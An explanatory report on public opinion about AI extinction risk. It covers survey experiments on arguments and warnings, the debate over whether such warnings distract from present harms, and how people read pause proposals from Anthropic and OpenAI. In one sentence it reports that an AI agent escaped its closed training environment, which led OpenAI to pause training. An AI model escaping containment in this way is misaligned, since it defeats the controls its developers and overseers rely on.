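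In one of the surveys, 92% of people thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk, so hopelessness does not seem to be the obstacle to mobilising them. But when asked who could make a meaningful difference, they rated governments 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens only 3.0. This is a problem for campaigns, which have to convince people that their own signature or phone call will influence the government.

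### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) invited comparison between AI and other threats in its May 2023 statement, which placed extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the group asked another 1,101 people to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could contain several reasons.

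| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of the people who cited other problems were objecting to the word "alongside," which can mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class, or merely that it should be on the list. Those who took it in the strongest sense found the comparison absurd. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities points out that some of them might well have supported measures against the risk, because they were objecting to the comparison. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger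 people were particularly likely to say that other problems mattered more (43%, compared with 28% of older people).

The people who answered "not yet" instead took the weakness of existing AI as a sufficient answer to the warning. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation properly. The statement gave them no reason to think anyone must prepare in advance. These comments date from 2023, and AI models have improved so much since then that this argument has probably weakened more than the others. The beliefs that AI will do only what its programmers tell it to, or that someone can always switch it off, may have lasted better because they don't depend on how capable the latest model is.

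People's stated reasons are not always their real ones. Someone who finds the statement alarmist may cite climate change when a survey asks for a reason, and answering the point about climate change would not persuade them. Rethink Priorities also did not sort the comments of people who agreed. Anyone who agreed because they dislike AI in general, or because they were thinking of criminals who use it, counts as a supporter of the statement even though they misread it too.

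### Eleven arguments and a text about music

In 2024, AI Impacts tested whether arguments that AI poses an existential risk change people's estimates of that risk. In four small polls, about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated it and made the estimate again.

Their first estimates were high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. That median is about double the one Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from all causes combined. The questions differ, since AI Impacts included disempowerment, set no deadline and asked people to assume that someone builds the technology. People also gave much lower figures when they chose from buttons marked with ranges, such as "less than 1%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Many of them probably had no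 figure in mind until the survey asked for one.

In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so it's not certain that the arguments had any effect.

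In the first poll, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. This baffled the researchers, particularly because many of those who became less worried had called the argument fairly compelling. They eventually attributed the result to the counterarguments printed beneath each argument. In two later polls they left the counterarguments out, and estimates rose on average. The explanation is plausible, but AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so something else may have differed between the polls. The role of counterarguments matters for campaigns because the rise of 1.3 points comes from people who heard only one side, whereas a warning in a newspaper or on television usually draws a reply.

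One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

The control's high rating shows that people who call a text "compelling" don't necessarily mean that it gave them a reason to believe its conclusion. They may mean that it was clear, or that they agreed with it, as most people would with a claim about AI and music. This fits O'Keefe's finding that people's judgements of persuasiveness hardly predict which message works. One participant rated an argument four out of five, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

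The control's effect on estimates is harder to interpret. Like people who read the real arguments, those who read the control saw a sentence announcing a threat to humanity and answered the same question twice. Either of these might raise estimates without any argument. A fair test would subtract the control's effect from that of each real argument, but with about 45 people per text, random variation would hide the difference. Still, the control ranked low on this measure, as one would expect if the real arguments had some effect.

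The argument from expert opinion was the worst of the eleven at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. A reader of AI Impacts' report offered an explanation. Participants read that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. The typical participant had just said 11%, and the average was 24%, so a figure that horrifies campaigners may have come as a relief. If so, people understood the number but drew the opposite of the intended conclusion. Researchers could test this by giving one group the figure and telling another only that many experts are worried. Distrust of the experts could also have contributed.

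The arguments that raised estimates the most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or changing the world too quickly. Arguments about a new kind of being, such as a "second species" with its own aims, raised them less. People who write warnings might learn from this, but the samples were so small that a repeat study could easily rank the arguments differently.

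### An evening at Harvard

An evening event on the subject changed people's beliefs more than a paragraph did. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing may find it easier to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

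About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. They chose among seven bands to estimate the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely without outside interference. The median rose by one band, the smallest increase possible, from 40–60% (midpoint 50%) to 60–80% (midpoint 70%). The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

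Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had known only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised it and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would create the same pattern.

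A split of 29 to six is too lopsided to be luck, so the evening, or taking part in the survey, did change people's answers. It's much less clear whether other audiences would respond the same way. There was no control group, such as people who attended a different talk and answered the same questions an hour apart. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before Soares spoke. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the poll was anonymous. Both authors took part in the event, and Soares has an obvious interest in evidence that the book's case persuades people. They acknowledge most of these limits. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, and the attention that *The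 Day After* attracted had faded within a month.

Randomised experiments, not all of them about extinction, also suggest that longer texts have a larger effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some people read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% in that group and 58% among people who did not read it. Menacing pictures of AI from films made no difference.

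In May 2024, another team gave a national sample of Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. The article about risks focused on harms such as lost jobs, surveillance and errors. It lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the article about benefits raised support for development by only 0.24 and did not reduce support for regulation. These effects are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't remove equivalent people from the control group, which had no article to read. Readers also became more likely to say that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI, and their trust in science fell a little, which might be a drawback for a campaign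 that relies on scientists as its messengers.

### The distraction complaint

Some people who worry about AI think that warnings about extinction do harm even when they persuade, because they draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. This complaint became common within weeks of the May 2023 statement. *Attention on existential risk from AI* collects many examples from that year. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the danger a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking the debate about regulation. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

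Some people in the industry made the same complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction "an absurd use of our time", and Nick Clegg, then at Meta, did not want futuristic predictions to draw attention away from more immediate problems. Academic ethicists agreed, and in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they blame technology leaders and the reporters who invite their predictions. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, also said that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

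These critics mean different things by distraction. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, makes a claim about power. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that a narrow group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the conversation. *Big bang, low bar* notes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Four researchers gave a more psychological account in the magazine Noema. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing.

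People have limited attention, but talk of extinction need not distract them from AI's present harms. It might instead take attention from subjects that have nothing to do with AI, or lead people to notice AI's other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument as a chain of premises and finds little support for several of them. For example, talk of extinction is supposed to distract by creating hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the talk and the investment. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a reply to the complaint published in TIME, doctoral researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argue that work on AI's present problems could also help to prevent extinction.

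### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

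Participants then rated to what extent AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upward because they tested many hypotheses.

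| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
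| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, at least for a few minutes. People did not generally become less worried about immediate harms, and most of the differences were towards slightly more worry. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but expected the impacts to be about equally large.

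One result fits the complaint. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This difference was clearly significant before the adjustment and narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 afterwards. A strict adjustment makes researchers less likely to report effects that aren't there, but here it also makes distraction harder to detect. The stronger reason to discount the result is that it didn't reappear in June, when the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. The average of the two experiments, weighted equally, is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so if the headlines distract people in this way, the effect is small.

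The ratings may also have missed the distraction critics have in mind. Someone can rate discrimination and extinction eight out of ten each and still spend all their time on extinction. Coleman and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Most participants agreed that extinction should be the very highest priority, but a separate group ranked it sixth of eight. Researchers would be more likely to detect distraction if they made people divide a fixed budget or choose which of two petitions to sign. Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions and support for AI policies in some of the experiments, but they used only the three kinds of rating to judge the critics' complaint.

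In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. The overview concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

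### Lawmakers, funders and the press

*Attention on existential risk from AI* examines whether fear of extinction distracted policymakers from AI's present harms in 2023. The evidence from Washington suggests that it didn't. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November is better evidence for the critics who see a distraction, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

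Funding and public interest did not visibly decline either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Well-known critics, including Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of publicity about extinction than before it. In a statistical analysis of Google searches, when searches about existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League also tended to rise and searches about copyright tended to fall. Most other topics showed no clear relationship.

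The author works on AI governance, sympathizes more with the people who worry about existential risk, and admits that each piece of evidence is weak. The pieces also share a weakness, because interest in all AI topics soared after ChatGPT appeared. Present harms could have gained attention in 2023 and still have received less than they would have without the warnings about extinction, and nobody can measure that difference. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe the most drastic version of the complaint, in which funders and lawmakers abandon present harms.

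Newspapers also still cover more immediate harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists put more weight than researchers do on tangible harms, such as misuse and misinformation. Both analyses appeared before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the appeals that followed it, so the balance may have changed. Article counts also can't show which stories a minister read before setting a summit's agenda.

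At least one prominent critic no longer thinks that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which answered the May 2023 statement by arguing that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out in 2025, he said that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did so because, in the policy record since Biden's order, he had seen campaigners against present harms and campaigners against existential risk repeatedly benefit from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

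## How are warnings from AI companies and experts interpreted?

Most people can't check a technical argument about AI, so they have to judge whoever is making it. This is harder when the people giving the warning also build and sell the technology. Listeners tend to take such a warning in one of four ways:

- a sincere alarm from people who know the technology well
- an advertisement for how powerful the product is
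- a bid for rules that a big company can afford and its smaller rivals can't
- a reason to build the technology first, before someone less careful does

A listener can hold several of these views at once, because a company may believe its own warning and still profit from it. Expertise alone doesn't persuade people. The argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven that AI Impacts tested.

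### Anthropic's option to pause

The June 2026 warning came in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder. They wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They said this had not happened and was not inevitable. But Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. They feared that rare faults in today's models might compound as each model built the next, until people lost control.

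Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have a way to slow down or pause, and they expected Anthropic to use it if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic could stop immediately on its own, but they wrote that this would mainly change which company was in the lead. The company promised research and meetings on how a pause might work, but did not promise to slow down in the meantime.

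Anthropic said it would support a pause only if other developers joined and everyone could verify it, but much of the press dropped these conditions. Good Morning America's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development* (2026) gave viewers the simplest version of the proposal, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* presented it as a request to competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) added a date, saying that self-improvement could arrive within two years, whereas Anthropic had written that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI* (2026) stated both conditions in its opening.

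Campaigners who broadly share the same goal disagreed about what the post meant. ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, told its supporters in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that the wording was deliberately vague, so that worried voters and eager investors could each read it the way they wanted. It pointed to a CNN interview in which Clark, asked whether the industry should slow down, began by saying of the technology, "We're going to keep building it." Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, took the post as a sign that companies were starting to support a pause, and said in the institute's *Statement* (2026) that this "should give everyone hope".

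ControlAI is right about the wording, though Anthropic's stated expectation of joining a verified pause has some value. "Anthropic wants a way to pause AI" would have been accurate and just as short as the headlines people saw. The mistake probably did some harm, because a company that tells everyone to stop and then carries on looks hypocritical. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made that charge. According to Outlook Business, he complained that Anthropic warned of the end of humanity and then "race[d] ahead anyway", and summed up its message as "you want the government to save us from... you".

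### Alarm or advertisement?

People who see Anthropic's post as an advertisement point first to its timing. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a week earlier, and that investors had just valued it at $965 billion. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, and called the post a "cost-free piece of rhetoric". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the post was not a genuine call to slow down, and that AI writing more code showed it was a helpful tool rather than a great leap. ControlAI adds that AI companies pitch recursive self-improvement, the same danger the post warns the public about, to their investors as the way to get decisively ahead.

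Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". But Dario Amodei, the chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he had a company to promote. The share sale may explain why Anthropic published in June, but it can't explain a worry he already had in 2016.

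Some outsiders took the warning seriously. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treated the post as arguably more important than the company's open quarrels with the American government at the time. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found in the post "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". That seems about right. Favaro and Clark reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, which an advertiser would be unlikely to admit. Several news reports repeated the figure without the caveat, which made the post seem more boastful than it was.

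Even if a warning is an advertisement, the danger may be real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and is sure that the company would issue a warning if it were. How far the warning should move the listener depends on how often the company would warn about a harmless system:

- If it would do so 20% of the time, the listener's estimate should rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%.
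- If it would do so 90% of the time, because warnings attract customers, the estimate should rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), or about 11%.

The cynical listener is right to nearly ignore the warning, but has no reason to worry less because of it. Critics are mistaken when they conclude that a warning is false because the people giving it profit from it. They still need an argument about the technology itself, such as Giansiracusa's.

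A company can make its warnings more informative by accepting losses that it wouldn't accept if the warnings were insincere. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in spring 2026 because it was too good at finding flaws in software. Yet sceptics counted that decision as part of the same pattern of startling announcements, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also makes it sound very good. Stopping work is harder to dismiss than withholding a release, because a company gains little publicity from a model it hasn't trained.

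### Rules that burden smaller rivals

The accusation that Anthropic wants rules to hold back competitors is older than the June post. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. In October 2025, while he was still at the White House, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) notes that he was replying to a post by Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

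It is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture, because compliance costs weigh more on small firms and established companies in other industries have used safety rules against newcomers. But a rule's text shows which firms it burdens. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic and a few other large companies, not to the start-ups that Sacks was worried about. A firm might still gain from a law that its largest rivals find harder to obey, or from one that prevents a stricter law.

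By August 2026 the complaint had changed, and David Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. The phrase is about bureaucracy rather than competition, so it could persuade people who don't care which AI company wins. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

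Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur whom Willison (2026) quotes, made a sharper version of the objection a few days after the June post. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow self-improvement, it could stop using its best model for its own research on the most advanced AI while giving everyone else access to that model. The leading company would then stop advancing while others caught up, and no single company would gain too much power. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he was pointing out that Anthropic had chosen the arrangement that favoured Anthropic.

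American competition law reflects some of this suspicion. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Even sincere companies might therefore need a government's permission to do what the June post describes.

In September 2026, Amodei went further than Favaro and Clark had. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and acknowledged that his company's warnings had led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, though agreeing with the essay did not commit them to slowing down, and Giansiracusa had said in June that Musk never would.

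The political communication scholar Dave Karpf welcomed Amodei's complaint about commercial races but rejected the idea that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that self-policing is wrong even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Proving its sincerity is therefore not enough for a company to win such a listener's support for its plan. It might do better to propose an outside regulator with the power to overrule it.

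### A reason to build it first

A government that believes a technology could give someone overwhelming power may decide that it needs to get it first. In the best-known example, a letter signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939 warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. Officials in Washington did not take this as advice against building a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, and six years later the United States had the bomb. The committee moved slowly, though, and a British report of 1941 did more than the letter to start the full programme.

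American officials have drawn a similar conclusion about AI, often objecting that a slowdown would give China the lead. In the week of Anthropic's June post, Trump signed an order that gives the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before their release, The Jakarta Post reported. The White House acknowledged the power of Mythos, though some officials accused the company of exaggerating. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had reportedly placed engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, and the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. These measures had causes besides the June post, but they show that a government can take the danger seriously and respond by seeking more access to the technology while restricting access for others.

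AI companies apply the same reasoning to themselves. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Listeners who accept this will hear a warning about AI partly as an argument for Anthropic.

The usual reply to the argument for racing is that building superintelligence first only helps if the winner can control it. Having its own missiles makes a country safer from a rival's, but a superintelligence that escapes control is no less dangerous if Americans built it. This reply works only for audiences worried about losing control. Most company warnings also mention cyberattacks and economic power, so they give officials good reasons to race along with the reasons not to.

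### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

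They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to tell when a model reaches a threshold. Lower scores are better, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. They would set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do. However, Constantin points out that they did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories obey it or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't.

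Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, read OpenAI's post as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is easy to believe because, near the beginning, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and says that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. But Downes goes a little too far, since the company has committed itself to a principle that critics can quote back at it. For now, though, the limit has no number, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it.

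According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure a week before the proposal and published the company's scores. OpenAI was asking laboratories to agree among themselves, while Anthropic was looking more to lawmakers. Amodei's second essay, also from November, set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them.

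Campaigners had reasons for doubt before they saw the proposal. On June 8, four days after Anthropic's post, OpenAI had published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which compares AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America and imagines an international organisation that could help the world to slow development "when needed". Some people took this as a call for a slowdown, but ControlAI objected that the same post restated OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Brockman was also the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. In that article, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called OpenAI's spring policy ideas a real improvement on its earlier ones but pointed to this lobbying. People who know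 about the donations can reasonably ask which of Brockman's two positions his money supports.

### How much does the messenger matter?

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts surveyed. But someone who expects a company to be reckless might well believe its warning that its product is dangerous and still reject the rules it proposes. Pollsters who want to know how people interpret these warnings should ask separately whether a company is honest about the risks and whether it should help decide how to address them.

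To measure how much a warning's source matters, researchers have to give people the same text and vary only its named author. The classic experiment of this kind is reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). Students read identical articles on four topics, each attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. For example, an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The net share of students who moved towards the article's position was about 23% when they trusted the source and about 7% when they didn't, although both groups learned the facts equally well.

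Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. A later meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that this delayed effect occurs only under particular conditions, so a company can't count on it. But the effect suggests that surveys taken straight after a warning may exaggerate how much it matters who gave the warning.

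Speakers are also more believable when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students arguments about the powers of prosecutors and said they came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that prosecutors should have less power, but was highly persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

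An AI company that calls its own product dangerous probably gains credibility with listeners who think it is speaking against its own interest. But listeners who believe that talk of danger helps sell AI, or that regulation keeps out competitors, will see the company as arguing for itself, like a criminal who argues for weaker prosecutors. Experiments on AI warnings should therefore include critics with nothing to sell, and should ask participants what they think each messenger stands to gain.

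### Did early warnings create the AI companies?

Some people think that warnings about superintelligence have already backfired by inspiring the companies now trying to build it. They usually mean the warnings of Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yudkowsky also did much to develop the idea of recursive self-improvement, which *RSI Is the New AGI* traces back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Anthropic's June warning therefore draws a good deal on the ideas of people who wanted nobody to build superintelligence.

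Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015, Altman praised the book on his blog and called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He and Musk co-founded OpenAI that December. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

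This is strong evidence that the warnings influenced OpenAI's founders, and the 2015 email is an almost pure example of the fourth reading. The tweet is weaker evidence, since Altman wrote it more than seven years after the event, about a man who had become one of the company's fiercest critics. Amodei, by contrast, says he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up the search for treatments for disease, and came to understand the risks later. He then worked at OpenAI for five years, and all of Anthropic's other founders had worked there too. If warnings were essential to OpenAI, they were indirectly essential to Anthropic, but this is an inference and Amodei has not said it.

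The warnings were decisive only if, without them, OpenAI's founders would have done something else with their money and talent, nobody else would have started a similar company within a few years, and Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, would have moved much more slowly with no competitor. The first condition is plausible, given Altman's account. The other two are doubtful, because neural networks had been improving rapidly since 2012, large companies were already hiring the researchers, and Google's staff invented the design that today's language models use. The warnings probably influenced who built advanced AI and may have brought it forward somewhat, but the commercial reasons to build it would have existed without them.

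## Which harms move people to act?

Most people who worry about AI do nothing about it, just as most supporters of the nuclear freeze never signed a petition or wrote to their representative. Two recent studies looked for the harms most likely to move people to act. Extinction came last in both, but jobs came first in one and the environment came first in the other. Campaigners have drawn firmer conclusions from each study than its design allows.

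### Eighteen messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 MaxDiff questions, each comparing four messages.

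Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did modestly well. Respondents tended to pick messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

People made nearly 16,000 sets of choices, and each message appeared about 3,500 times. On a scale from −100 (always picked as the worst) to +100 (always picked as the best), the margin of error for one message is about two to four points, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps. The wording is a bigger worry, because each theme is represented by just three sentences. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that it pulled its theme below zero, while the other two averaged about zero. Three different sentences about existential risk might also have scored quite differently.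 The messages about children all scored much alike, so that result probably depends less on the wording.

Some groups departed from the overall pattern:

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of the six themes |
| Aged 25–34 | Most receptive to messages about inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More attentive to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Strongest response to children and jobs |
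| People without children | Children still came second |
| Women | More drawn than men to messages about children |
| Trump voters and the oldest people | More receptive to messages about weapons |

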